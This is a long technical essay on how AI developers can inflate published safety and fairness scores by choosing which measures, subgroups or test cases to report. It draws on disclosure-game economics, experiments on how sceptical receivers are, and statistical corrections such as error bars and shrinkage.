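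Developers can also choose which fairness measure to report, a problem that more data cannot solve. Of the 12 measures that Meding and Hagendorff calculated for race, four indicated a bias against white people and eight a bias against black people. *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how people assess the fairness of AI, cites a count of 109 proposed measures, of which more than 20 are in wide use.

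In an invented example, a safety filter blocks 80% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 20% of harmless ones in both English and Arabic. Half of the English requests are harmful, but only a fifth of the Arabic ones are. Out of 100 English requests, the filter blocks 40 harmful and 10 harmless ones, so 80% of the blocked requests are harmful. Out of 100 Arabic requests, it blocks 16 of each, so only 50% are. The developer could report equal error rates while a critic reported that a blocked Arabic request is much more likely to have been harmless, and both would be correct. Averaging over more subgroup results would make both measures more precise but would not make them agree.

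The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) explains that both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of choosing its measure to mislead.

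A developer can also influence which subgroup appears worse affected by choosing whether to report differences or ratios. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the groups with the largest differences in risk are not always those with the largest ratios. Suppose a model update raises the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 3% in one language and from 20% to 30% in another. The rate triples in the first language, but it rises by more percentage points in the second.

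A developer can choose both the measure and the grouping, since every measure is available for every grouping. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes an index of how much the measures disagree about a single model, and recalculates it for different groupings of people. The experiments use photographs of faces without demographic labels, so the groups are only stand-ins for real ones. With 20 measures and 134 attributes, a developer would have 2,680 comparisons to choose from. Many would be closely related, so the gain would be smaller than from the same number of independent results. But where two measures count different things, the developer still gains by choosing between them, however many cells each one covers.

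## The case that a sceptical evaluator removes the gain

The developers in the last two sections gain because the evaluator takes published scores at face value. An evaluator who knows that the developer chose what to publish can allow for that choice. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that a seller who faces suspicious buyers can end up revealing even unfavourable information. Economists call this process unravelling.

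### How silence unravels

Suppose a developer has tested its model in Arabic, and the score is equally likely to be 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100. The evaluator knows that the developer has a score but not what it is. The developer can publish the true score or stay silent, and it wants the highest possible rating.

If every developer stayed silent, the evaluator would rate each one at the average, 80. A developer with a 90 or 100 would then get a higher rating by publishing. But if those developers publish, a silent developer must have a 60, 70 or 80, so the evaluator rates it at 70. A developer with an 80 now publishes too, which lowers the rating for silence to 65, so a developer with a 70 also publishes. Only a developer with a 60 has nothing to gain by publishing, and the evaluator rates a silent developer at 60. Every developer ends up with a rating equal to its true score.

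The same reasoning applies to the four-cell example, where the model scored 95 in English and 85 in other languages. If the developer publishes only the 95, an evaluator who knows that the other score exists will assume the worst about it. The developer therefore does better to publish the 85 as well. The evaluator then averages the two scores to get 90, which removes the selection gain of 5 points.

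According to Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, the argument requires that readers can verify what the sender discloses, that disclosure costs almost nothing, that readers know the sender has the information, and that they draw the right conclusion when the sender discloses nothing.

Publishing a score may harm an AI developer. For example, attackers could learn from a low Arabic score which language to use. Suppose publishing any score harms the developer as much as losing 12 points of its rating. A developer with a score of 70 would end up with the equivalent of 58 if it published, so it would stay silent, because the evaluator never rates silence below 60.

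### When the evaluator does not know which tests exist

An evaluator often cannot tell whether a developer has withheld a score or never ran the test. In the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 model of this problem, a sender may or may not have a piece of evidence, and the reader knows only how likely the sender is to have it. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) summarises Dye's result. Senders publish evidence above some threshold and withhold the rest, so that they look like senders who have no evidence.

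In the Arabic example, suppose there is an even chance that the developer never ran the test. If developers with a 60 or 70 stay silent, five out of seven silent developers have no score, and their models would average 80. The other two have a 60 and a 70, so the evaluator rates a silent developer at (5 × 80 + 60 + 70)/7 = 75.7. A developer with an 80 still publishes, but one with a 70 does not, so the unravelling stops there.

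The table below repeats the calculation for other probabilities. The last column gives the average gain for developers that ran the test.

| Probability that the developer ran the test | Rating of silence | Scores withheld | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive evaluator, who ignores silence | 80 | 60 and 70 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 75.7 | 60 and 70 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 67.1 | 60 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 61.0 | 60 | 0.2 |
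| 100% | 60 | 60 or none | 0 |

If half of developers have run the test, a sceptical evaluator removes less than a third of what they would gain from a naive one. They still gain 4.3 points on average, but at the expense of the developers that never ran the test, whose models the evaluator rates at 75.7 instead of 80. The average change across all developers is therefore zero.

If an evaluator knows how likely each result is and how developers choose what to publish, and updates correctly, its ratings equal the true scores on average, however many breakdowns the developer can choose from. A fully sceptical evaluator therefore removes the expected gain even when unravelling fails and some results stay unpublished, although individual developers can still get a better rating than they deserve.

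An evaluator who underestimates how many subgroup scores the developer chose from removes only part of the gain. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the developer publishes the best of 100. This raises the reported score by 25.1 points on average. An evaluator who believes the developer chose from only ten scores subtracts 15.4 points, which leaves an average gain of 9.7 points.

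### Dropping test cases

Gao extends the problem to large datasets from which the sender can drop any observations. Readers can more easily check that the submitted data are real than that nothing is missing.

Suppose a safe model passes 90% of test cases and an unsafe one passes 60%. A developer runs 1,000 cases on an unsafe model and gets 600 passes and 400 failures. If it drops 333 of the failures, it can report 600 passes and 67 failures, which is what a safe model would produce in 667 cases. An evaluator who knows that the developer ran 1,000 cases will notice that a third are missing, but one who does not know this cannot tell the developer from an honest one that ran a smaller test.

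In the equilibrium that Gao studies, senders with bad results publish a selection that looks like the complete data of senders with better ones. Readers know that some senders do this, so they doubt everyone who submits such data. Senders with bad results but a lot of data gain, while those with good results but little data lose. The developer of a safe model can avoid suspicion by running more cases. For example, the developer of an unsafe model could not publish 900 passes and 100 failures unless it had run at least 1,500 cases. As readers become more certain how much data each sender has, the outcome approaches what it would be if they knew everything.

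### Suspicion of extra tests

Uncertainty about what a developer has tested can also hurt the developer. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) describes a sender that first runs a public experiment and has to report the outcome. The sender can then run more experiments in private and publish only the outcomes it likes. The paper's example is a drug company, which has to register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved.

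If the evaluator knows how many extra tests a developer can run, the developer can prove that it is hiding nothing. For example, a developer that can run exactly five more tests could run five uninformative ones and publish all the results. The evaluator would then know that no other results exist, and the developer would do as well as if it could promise to run no extra tests.

If the reader does not know the number, the sender has no such proof. Suppose a regulator can ban a model, allow a restricted release or allow a full release. After the public test, the regulator thinks the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe and would allow a restricted release. The developer could then run a decisive test in private and publish the result only if the model is safe. If the regulator did not suspect this, a safe model would get a full release and an unsafe one would keep its restricted release.

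A regulator who suspects private testing will give the developer less credit for the public test alone. Dai and colleagues prove that when the developer's ideal public test can leave it tempted to run more tests in private, some kinds of uncertainty about its capacity to do so make it worse off in every equilibrium. It would do better if it could commit to running no further tests. The problem disappears if the public test always leads either to the best decision the developer can hope for or to certainty that the model is unsafe, because private tests could not then improve the developer's outcome.

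### The disclosure game of Iakovlev and Liang

The theorem that the gain vanishes as the number of attributes grows assumes a naive evaluator. Iakovlev and Liang extend it to a sceptical evaluator in Proposition 1. This evaluator knows the score in every cell but not which cell the other party belongs to. For example, an insurer might have a model's full test results without knowing how a particular company uses the model. The company reveals some attributes of its use, and the insurer draws conclusions from which ones the company chose to reveal.

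Proposition 1 shows that in equilibria where nobody randomises, the best-placed company's gain, averaged over all possible scores, is at most the largest gain available from a naive insurer. That upper limit tends to zero under the assumptions of the original theorem.

The reason is fairly simple when no two disclosures earn the same rating. Every company that can truthfully make the highest-rated disclosure will do so, because any other would earn it a lower rating. The insurer therefore knows that the companies making this disclosure are the whole subgroup, and it gives them the subgroup average, just as a naive insurer would.

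The bound can fail for particular sets of scores that produce ties. Suppose a company can reveal only one attribute, and the model scores 100 for uses that are either English or single-turn but not both, and 0 for all others. Every subgroup defined by one attribute averages 50, so a naive insurer always gives a rating of 50. But companies with exactly one of the two attributes could reveal it, while half of those with both reveal "English" and the other half reveal "single-turn", with a third attribute deciding which. Two thirds of the companies making each disclosure would then have a score of 100, so a sceptical insurer would rate them at 67. Companies whose use is neither English nor single-turn could not imitate them.

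Iakovlev and Liang state the bound without excluding ties, but ties almost never occur when scores vary continuously. Their main text also leaves the limit on disclosed attributes out of its definition of the game. The result needs this limit because a company could otherwise reveal its exact cell.

Proposition 1 has little bearing on a regulator who reads a system card, because the regulator does not already know the score in every cell. The general result above is more relevant. It shows that correct beliefs about the developer's choices reduce the expected gain to zero.

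### A critic who selects in the other direction

A critic who publishes unfavourable results can offset some of the effect of the developer's selection, even if the reader is naive. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study two opposed advocates and a reader who averages whatever they publish. In their example, a fifth of all results are 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate publishes only 9s and the other only 4s. If the reader gives both sides equal weight, the reader's estimate is 6.5, because the rare 9s count as much as the common 4s.

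Cao and Sun solve this by giving each result a fixed amount of space before anyone knows what it is. An advocate that withholds a result loses that result's space and cannot use it for a better one. If both advocates start with the same amount of space, the one publishing 9s can fill only a fifth of its share, while the one publishing 4s can fill four fifths. The reader then sees one 9 for every four 4s and arrives at the correct average of 5 without having to be suspicious.

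This works for large collections of results when both advocates use the same kind of evidence. For safety scores, someone would have to fix the list of subgroups before testing, and a critic would need their own results for comparable subgroups. If each side could instead fill its space with its most extreme results, the reader's average would depend only on those results and how the space was divided.

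### Guessing what a sender has withheld

Economists have used a simple game to test how sceptical people are. In the version by Jin and colleagues, the sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high. If Grossman and Milgrom's argument held, receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

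Senders withheld low numbers, and how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess. Those expectations were accurate on average. Repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical. According to Farina and Leccese, senders in this experiment revealed almost everything when players both got continuous feedback and switched roles.

Farina and Leccese repeated the game without feedback. Thirty students acted as senders and 30 as receivers for 50 rounds. The senders revealed a 5 in 95% of cases but a 2 in only 29% and a 1 in 6%. The numbers they withheld averaged 1.79, and the receivers' guesses averaged 2.25. Farina and Leccese describe these guesses in their introduction as close to three, the naive guess, but their detailed results show that receivers were more suspicious, making 62% of the correction from the naive guess to the true average.

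Another 60 students played with two numbers, and the sender could reveal both, one or neither. This is closer to a report that gives some subgroup scores and obviously omits others. Farina and Leccese expected the omission to make receivers more suspicious. The senders expected this too, and they revealed 1s and 2s in 33% of cases, compared with 17% in the simpler game.

The receivers did not become more suspicious. Their average guess for withheld numbers rose to 2.58, while the true average was about 1.87, so they made only 37% of the necessary correction. In more than a third of rounds, the sender revealed one number and hid the other. The hidden number was higher in only about 13% of these rounds, yet receivers' guesses for it were about as high as when the sender hid both. Senders revealed more than in the simpler game but still raised the average guess by more, about 0.25 per number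 compared with 0.20.

Montero and Sheth tested two ways of making receivers more sceptical. In one treatment, pairs of receivers could discuss the sender's behaviour for up to a minute before guessing. In the other, the instructions described the sender as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Neither change made a statistically significant difference to the guesses. Senders with middling numbers withheld them more often than was in their interest.

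### Judging evidence the sender has selected

In these games the receiver can see that something is missing. The experiment by Farina and colleagues more closely resembles the case of a developer that fills its report with its best scores. They recruited 414 students. Each sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, and then saw some balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. As made up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow urn. The sender could show the receiver at most one or at most three balls, and the receiver estimated the probability that the urn was red.

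If the sender draws one ball and shows an A, the correct estimate is 82%. If it draws ten and always shows the best, an A should raise the estimate from 50% to only about 60%. With 50 balls, even a yellow urn produces at least one A more than 99% of the time, so the receiver learns almost nothing from seeing one. Farina and colleagues prove that if the number of balls a sender can show stays fixed, the receiver learns less and less as the pool becomes very large. A sceptical evaluator is therefore not misled by a few scores from a huge pool, but also learns almost nothing from them.

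When senders had 10 or 50 balls, they used at least 95% of the space available, so a rule requiring them to fill it would have changed little. Most chose their best balls, but a minority avoided showing good balls from a yellow urn, even though this cost them money. With 50 balls and room for three, 17% of senders did this. As a result, the balls shown were more informative than if every sender had chosen the best ones.

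After seeing an A, receivers estimated 82% on average when the sender had drawn one ball and 64% when it had drawn 50. An estimate above 50% was justified because not all senders were trying to mislead them. But given how senders behaved, estimates were 10 percentage points too high on average in the treatment where senders drew 50 balls and could report only one. When the sender had more balls to choose from, receivers lowered their estimates for evidence of the same quality, but by only 64% to 80% as much as they should have, depending on the treatment.

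Letting senders show more balls helped receivers only when the pool was small. With ten balls, the correlation between the receivers' estimates and the true colour of the urn rose from 0.26 to 0.62 when senders could show three balls instead of one. With 50 balls, the correlation was 0.23 when senders could show one ball and 0.15 when they could show three, a difference that was not statistically significant.

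Across these experiments, people made between about a third and four fifths of the necessary correction. A professional evaluator might do better, but in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical. A regulator rarely gets that feedback, because unpublished scores usually stay unpublished. If a regulator made two thirds of the necessary correction, a developer that published the best of 100 independent scores with a standard deviation of 10 points would still gain about 8 of the original 25 points.

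## How much each published average averages over

Iakovlev and Liang proved that the gain from choosing which results to publish vanishes when every published average covers exponentially many cells, while Komiyama and Maehara found that it persists when every published result is a single dataset. A developer that leaves only a few attributes undisclosed falls between these cases because each of its averages covers a few cells. Neither paper gives figures for such a developer, so the bounds below are new calculations from the rule √(2V log K), where V is the variance of a candidate and K is the number of candidates.

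### Exact averages over independent cells

Suppose the cells are independent and the developer knows each cell's score exactly. Let s be the standard deviation of a single cell's score, and let m be the smallest number of attributes the developer has to leave undisclosed. If the developer can choose any subgroup, V is at most s²/2^m and K is at most 3^n, so the gain is at most s × √(2n ln 3 / 2^m).

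The table gives this bound in multiples of s for two developers, one that can disclose up to half of the attributes and one that can disclose up to 90%.

| Attributes | Undisclosed (half disclosed) | Gain at most | Undisclosed (90% disclosed) | Gain at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.21 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.009 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 50 | under 0.000001 | 10 | 0.46 |
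| 200 | 100 | under 0.000001 | 20 | 0.02 |

Both gains tend to zero, as the theorem implies, but the second developer's gain is still large well past 40 attributes. The bound is fairly close to the true gain in that range. If the developer discloses a fixed set of 36 out of 40 attributes, there are 2^36 subgroups that share no cells. If the cells are normally distributed, the best of these subgroups scores 1.7s above the mean on average, so the true gain lies between 1.7s and 2.3s. Real scores would often reach the top of the scale before rising that far.

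### The threshold at log₂(n)

The theorem applies when the developer discloses any fixed share of the attributes below 100%. The formula gives a weaker condition: the gain vanishes as long as 2^m grows faster than n, so m only has to exceed log₂(n) by a growing margin. If the developer leaves log₂(n) + c attributes undisclosed, the gain is at most about 1.5s/2^(c/2), however large n is. The developer could therefore disclose all but 18 of 1,000 attributes, or all but 28 of a million, and still gain less than a tenth of s.

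Iakovlev and Liang also give a more abstract condition, under which the variance V of each evaluation has to shrink faster than 1/K. They note that their main model fails this condition when the evaluator can see a large share of the attributes. Such a strict condition makes sense if the evaluations can have any distribution, because their expected maximum can then be nearly as large as √(KV). Averages of many independent scores rarely fall far from their mean, so here the variance only has to shrink faster than 1/log K.

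If m stays fixed while n grows, the gain rises until it reaches the top of the scale. Suppose each cell passes or fails with equal probability. *On the Statistics of the Number of Fixed-Dimensional Subcubes* (2023), a paper on random subsets of a cube, gives the probability that all 2^m cells in a particular subgroup pass as (1/2)^(2^m). With three undisclosed attributes, the subgroup has eight cells and the probability is 1 in 256.

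With 13 attributes, a developer that always discloses the same ten has 1,024 subgroups that share no cells. The probability that none of them is perfect is (255/256)^1,024, or about 2%, so the developer has about a 98% chance of being able to publish a truthful score of 100 for a model that fails in about half of all cells. For any fixed m, each additional attribute doubles the number of separate subgroups, so the chance that at least one is perfect approaches 100%. If the scores are continuous, some subgroup will come close to the maximum for the same reason.

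The expected number of perfect subgroups falls sharply once the number of undisclosed attributes exceeds log₂(n), where n is the total number of attributes. With 20 attributes, log₂(n) is about 4.3, and the expected number is 4,845 with four undisclosed attributes, 0.12 with five and about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ with six.

Aslanyan, Arsenyan and colleagues (2024) reached the same threshold by a different route in *RDNF Oriented Analytics to Random Boolean Functions*. They study how far random yes-or-no functions can be simplified, which depends on the largest blocks of "yes" values. They show that if each cell passes with probability p, perfect subgroups with more than about log₂(n / -log₂ p) undisclosed attributes become vanishingly rare as the number of attributes, n, grows. This threshold is log₂(n) for p = 1/2 and 2.7 higher for p = 0.9. With 20 attributes and a 90% pass rate, the largest perfect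 subgroup would typically cover 128 of the roughly one million cells.

### A test set of fixed size

In the theorem's model, the evaluation grows with the number of attributes. Even with one test case per cell, ten attributes require 1,024 cases and 40 require about 1.1 trillion. A real developer has a fixed number of cases, N, and can label them with as many attributes as it likes. A subgroup defined by h attributes contains about N/2^h cases, however many attributes the developer has labelled. Extra attributes therefore give the developer more subgroups to choose from without making any subgroup's average more precise.

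Suppose a developer has 10,000 test cases and its model has a true pass rate of 90% in every subgroup. The table uses the same formula to show how far the measured pass rate of the best subgroup defined by exactly h attributes could exceed 90% on average. The formula holds for pass-or-fail results if the true pass rate is at least 50%.

| Disclosed attributes (h) | Cases per subgroup | Standard error (points) | Gain at most, n = 10 | Gain at most, n = 40 |
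|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 0.85 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 312 | 1.70 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| 6 | 156 | 2.40 | 10 (ceiling) | 10 (ceiling) |

The gain grows slowly with the total number of attributes. When three attributes are disclosed, increasing the total from 10 to 40 raises the number of candidates from 960 to 79,040 but adds less than a point to the bound. With 1,000 attributes, the bound would be 5.5 points. Disclosing more attributes has a much larger effect, because each one halves the number of cases in the average.

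In the last row, the formula gives more than the 10 points available, so its result isn't useful. Counting passes and failures directly gives a usable estimate. With ten attributes there are 13,440 candidates, and the best would score about 98% if they were independent. With 40 attributes there are 246 million candidates, and about 18 of them would have perfect scores by chance.

The gain in the first table misled only readers who applied a subgroup's score to the whole system. Here the true rate is 90% in every subgroup, so the entire gain is sampling error. It would mislead even a customer whose use exactly matches the published subgroup, and the score would probably fall if the developer retested that subgroup on new cases.

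A minimum subgroup size limits this error. If every published subgroup had to contain at least 1,250 of the 10,000 cases, a developer with ten attributes could gain at most 3.2 points. Keeping the gain below two points while allowing six disclosed attributes would take about 274,000 test cases.

### Subgroup sizes in practice

Real subgroups are often much smaller than N/2^h because attributes rarely divide the cases evenly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 5,000 diabetes patients to evaluate a system that predicts who will return to hospital. Of these patients, 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and six are female, over 80 and Hispanic. Gender, age and race together give 32 subgroups with an average of 156 patients each, but nearly half have fewer than 25.

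*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether known tricks can make a model comply with harmful requests. It starts from 264 prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards, and reports results for 11 types of attack. A model with a true pass rate of 90% on the original prompts for every hazard would have an 8% chance of a perfect score on any given hazard and a 60% chance of a perfect score on at least one. If each of the 121 combinations of hazard and attack also had 24 prompts and a 90% pass rate, a developer choosing among them would almost certainly find a perfect score.

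AILuminate, a broader safety benchmark from the same organisation, has more than 24,000 prompts per language across 12 hazards, or about 2,000 per hazard if they are evenly spread. If the true pass rate were 90%, choosing the best hazard would add at most 1.5 points. If a developer broke the results down further, each average would cover fewer prompts and be less precise.

Subgroups within one evaluation can also differ in size. The 14-point margin of error on Anthropic's multi-turn score for suicide and self-harm corresponds to about 47 independent conversations, if it is a 95% margin.

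General knowledge tests have the same problem. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose subjects have between 91 and 1,534 questions, with a median of 173. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3.1 points for the smallest subject and 0.8 for the largest. The smallest subjects are therefore the most likely to produce the highest or lowest score by luck.

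### Error bars around a selected score

The usual 95% margin of error for a pass rate p on N test cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 - p)/N). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use it with fewer than a few hundred test cases. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller evaluations did worse. They advise treating each sub-task separately, so a large benchmark does not make the formula reliable for a small sub-task.

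The usual formula also gives a perfect score a margin of error of zero, so 24 passes out of 24 implies a true rate of exactly 100%. This matters more when the developer selects its results, because the best subgroup will often have a perfect score. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval. For 24 passes out of 24, the Wilson interval runs from 86% to 100%, and the Bayesian interval is nearly the same.

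*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested a larger set of methods on evaluations with fewer than 100 cases. The simulations also favoured the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. Intervals based on the bootstrap, a common method that repeatedly resamples the data, were too narrow in nearly every setting. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Arawjo also cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

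Even a correct interval for one subgroup does not account for how the developer chose that subgroup. Among the 960 subgroups with three disclosed attributes in the example above, about 24 would have a 95% interval entirely above the true rate of 90%. The Šidák correction, which Arawjo's software applies to families of comparisons, would allow for this by widening each margin from 1.7 to 3.4 points. Like the correction that Meding and Hagendorff used, it works only if the reader knows how many subgroups the developer chose from.

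*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference between two scores only if their intervals do not overlap, and collecting more samples until the intervals are narrow enough. Arawjo objects that overlapping error bars do not show which of two options is better, and prefers an interval for the difference. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, the overlap rule requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, while an interval for the difference requires 2.8. Neither threshold is enough if the developer picked the larger score from hundreds of candidates.

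*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) directly corrects the winning score on leaderboards. The correction reduced the inflation caused by luck but left models with nearly equal scores hard to rank.

Very small test sets make such ties common. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines programs that improve a model's instructions by testing variants and keeping the best. In some runs with 16 test cases, between six and nine variants tied for the highest score, and the program kept the first. Before any selection, the errors in the starting version's scores on these small sets ranged from -30 to +7 points.

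Adding test cases reduces random error but doesn't correct the grader's mistakes. Developers often use another AI model to grade responses, and Arawjo found that statistical tests on such grades can produce false findings even when the grader agrees closely with people. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". A grader that is too lenient in one language would inflate that language's score no matter how many test cases the developer added. Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample of the responses and using their grades to correct the rest.

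### Pulling small subgroups towards the average

Statisticians often handle noisy subgroup scores with shrinkage, which moves each score part of the way towards the overall average. *PEBS* (2026), a paper about differences between human raters, states the classical rule, which gives the subgroup's own score a weight of τ²/(τ² + V) and the overall average the remaining weight. Here τ² is the variance of the true scores across subgroups and V is the sampling variance. V is larger for smaller subgroups, so their scores move further towards the average.

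Suppose the developer with 10,000 test cases uses six fixed attributes to divide them into 64 separate subgroups of about 156 cases. Each subgroup's score has a standard error of 2.4 points, and the true subgroup rates vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the 64 is expected to exceed the overall average by 7.3 points. The classical rule gives each subgroup's own score a weight of 41% and the overall average the rest, which reduces the expected difference to 3.0 points.

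The remaining 3.0 points reflect a real difference, so they mislead only a reader who applies the score to the whole system. If the subgroups' true rates were all equal, shrinkage would remove the entire gain. If those rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, shrinkage would leave each subgroup with 95% of its margin.

Medical researchers already use this approach. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) covers clinical trials that compare a treatment's effect across perhaps 10 to 30 subgroups chosen in advance. Regulators have proposed shrinkage for such comparisons in their guidance, and evidence from pairs of identical trials suggests that shrinkage can predict results better than separate subgroup estimates. For AI benchmarks, *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning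 Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar model that reduces the extra variability of tasks with few questions.

Shrinkage can also hide a problem. Suppose a model passes only 70% of 25 cases in a rare language, while the overall rate is 90% and the true rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the overall rate is used to estimate the sampling variance, the rule would raise the language's score to about 82%. If the model really is much less safe in that language, the adjusted score understates the problem.

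Herlihy and colleagues reduce this risk by also using results from related subgroups. For example, their method estimates the score for older Hispanic women partly from the results for other women, other older patients and other Hispanic patients. It still allows for an effect specific to that combination if the data support one. In their tests, the method was considerably more accurate than averaging each subgroup separately, especially for small subgroups, and could also outperform classical shrinkage.

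*SureMap* (2024) extends the idea to several customers who test the same model on their own data. Each customer can improve its subgroup estimates with summary statistics from the others or from the developer.

All these methods work best with results from every subgroup. A reader who sees only the developer's best scores cannot use them to estimate the overall average or the true spread, and would adjust each score towards an average that is too high.

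## Whether test cases that share an attribute score alike

Averaging over many cells reduces the selection gain only if high and low scores offset one another. If every English cell scores well for the same reason, the English average stays high however many cells it covers. The vanishing theorem assumes that cells are exchangeable, which means there is no reason before testing to expect cells that share an attribute to score more alike than other cells. But real test cases in the same language or on the same topic often do score alike.

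### Main effects and interactions

In the invented table of four cells, the overall average is 90. English cases score 5 points above it and other languages 5 below, while single-turn cases score 4 above and multi-turn cases 4 below. These differences are the main effects of the two attributes. Adding the main effects for English and single-turn cases to the average gives 99, but the actual score for English single-turn cases is 98. The 1-point difference is an interaction, an effect that depends on the combination of attributes.

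Any table of cell scores with n attributes can be split into an overall average, n main effects and 2^n - 1 - n interactions. A published average keeps the effects that involve only the disclosed attributes, and the others cancel out.

The main effects account for 41/42 of the variance between the four cells, or 98%. If the cells were exchangeable, all three effects would have the same expected size, so the two main effects would account for only two thirds. With ten attributes and exchangeable cells, the ten main effects would be 10 of 1,023 effects and account for about 1% of the expected variance. A developer that disclosed five of the ten attributes would keep 31 effects, or 3% of the expected variance. The gain vanishes under exchangeability because nearly all the variation lies in complicated interactions that the developer has to average away.

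### One decisive attribute

Assumption 1 requires that no reordering of the 2^n cells changes what anyone expects before the tests. Iakovlev and Liang also describe it more loosely, as requiring that permuting the labels and values of the attributes makes no difference. Renaming attributes and swapping "yes" with "no" produces far fewer reorderings than Assumption 1 covers. With two attributes, it produces 8 of the 24 possible orders, and with ten, it produces about 3.7 billion out of a total that has 2,640 digits.

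A counterexample, which is not in their paper, shows that this difference matters. Suppose one of the n attributes is picked uniformly at random, and then either "yes" or "no" is picked with equal probability as its favourable value. Every cell with the favourable value scores +1 and every other cell scores -1. Before the tests, nobody knows which attribute matters or in which direction, and every cell is equally likely to score +1 or -1.

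The cells are still not exchangeable if there are at least two attributes. Two cells that differ in only one attribute score alike with probability 1 - 1/n, where n is the number of attributes, because that attribute has a 1/n chance of being the decisive one. Cells that differ in every attribute never score alike. If the cells were exchangeable, every pair would have the same probability of scoring alike.

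The overall average is 0. Once the results are in, the developer can see which attribute matters and publish the favourable subgroup, which scores 1. Its gain is 1 for every n, and it has to disclose only one attribute. A developer reporting on a fixed deployment can do this only when the customer's use has the favourable value, which happens half the time, so its expected gain is 1/2 for every n.

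Example 9 in the paper is similar, except that "yes" is always the favourable value. Iakovlev and Liang point out that the cell with "yes" for every attribute is then certain to score 1 and the cell with every "no" is certain to score 0, which violates Assumption 1. Making the direction random removes that certainty, but the assumption still fails.

The theorem therefore requires more than the developer not knowing which attributes matter. Here the developer knows in advance that a single attribute will explain all the scores. Under exchangeability, a single attribute would almost never do so. With ten attributes and half the cells scoring +1, the probability is 20 in 4.5 × 10^306.

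### Many small effects

The gain can also persist when no single attribute has much effect on the score. Suppose each of n attributes raises or lowers the score by c, with the direction chosen at random, and the effects add up. The standard deviation between cells is then s = c√n. A developer that discloses a fraction a of the attributes, each at its favourable value, gains c from each one, for a total of acn, or a√n standard deviations.

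The table compares this gain with the range for independent cells. The developer can disclose half of the attributes, and the standard deviation between cells is 10 points in both cases.

| Attributes | Gain with independent cells (points) | Gain with additive effects (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 6.2 to 13.2 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 4.1 to 7.7 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 1.1 to 2.0 | 22.4 |

The additive gain is limited because scores cannot exceed 100. With an overall average of 50, the additive scores stay within the scale only up to 25 attributes. If a model already averages 90, the developer can gain at most 10 points.

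The gain persists even when main effects do not dominate. If they account for only a tenth of the variance and the rest behaves like independent cells, the developer would still gain at least 0.5 × √(20 × 0.1) = 0.71 standard deviations, or 7.1 points, with 20 attributes.

The gain also depends on how many attributes the developer can disclose. If it can disclose only a fixed number h, the additive gain is h/√n standard deviations, which tends to zero as n grows. The counterexample with one decisive attribute has the same correlations between cells (1 - 2d/n for two cells that differ in d attributes), but disclosing one attribute there yields a gain of a full standard deviation. The correlations between cells are therefore not enough to calculate the gain.

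### Exceptions in the original paper

Iakovlev and Liang give several examples in which the gain remains. In Example 5, described earlier, the score depends only on whether two attributes match. This is a pure interaction, so disclosing one attribute to someone who knows neither reveals nothing about the score, but disclosing both can produce a large gain. Strong interactions can therefore also preserve the gain, if they involve few enough attributes for the developer to disclose them all.

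In Example 16, the first attribute has a known effect. Scores lie between 0 and 1 if it is "yes" and between -1 and 0 if it is "no". The expected overall average is 0, but disclosing "yes" raises the expected score to 1/2, however many attributes there are. If the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the gain would be 25 points.

When some attributes have known effects, Iakovlev and Liang propose treating those attributes as already disclosed. If exchangeability holds for the remaining attributes, disclosing them brings no additional gain. This approach suits a customer who wants to use a model in Arabic and already has its Arabic score, but it does not help a naive evaluator of the whole system.

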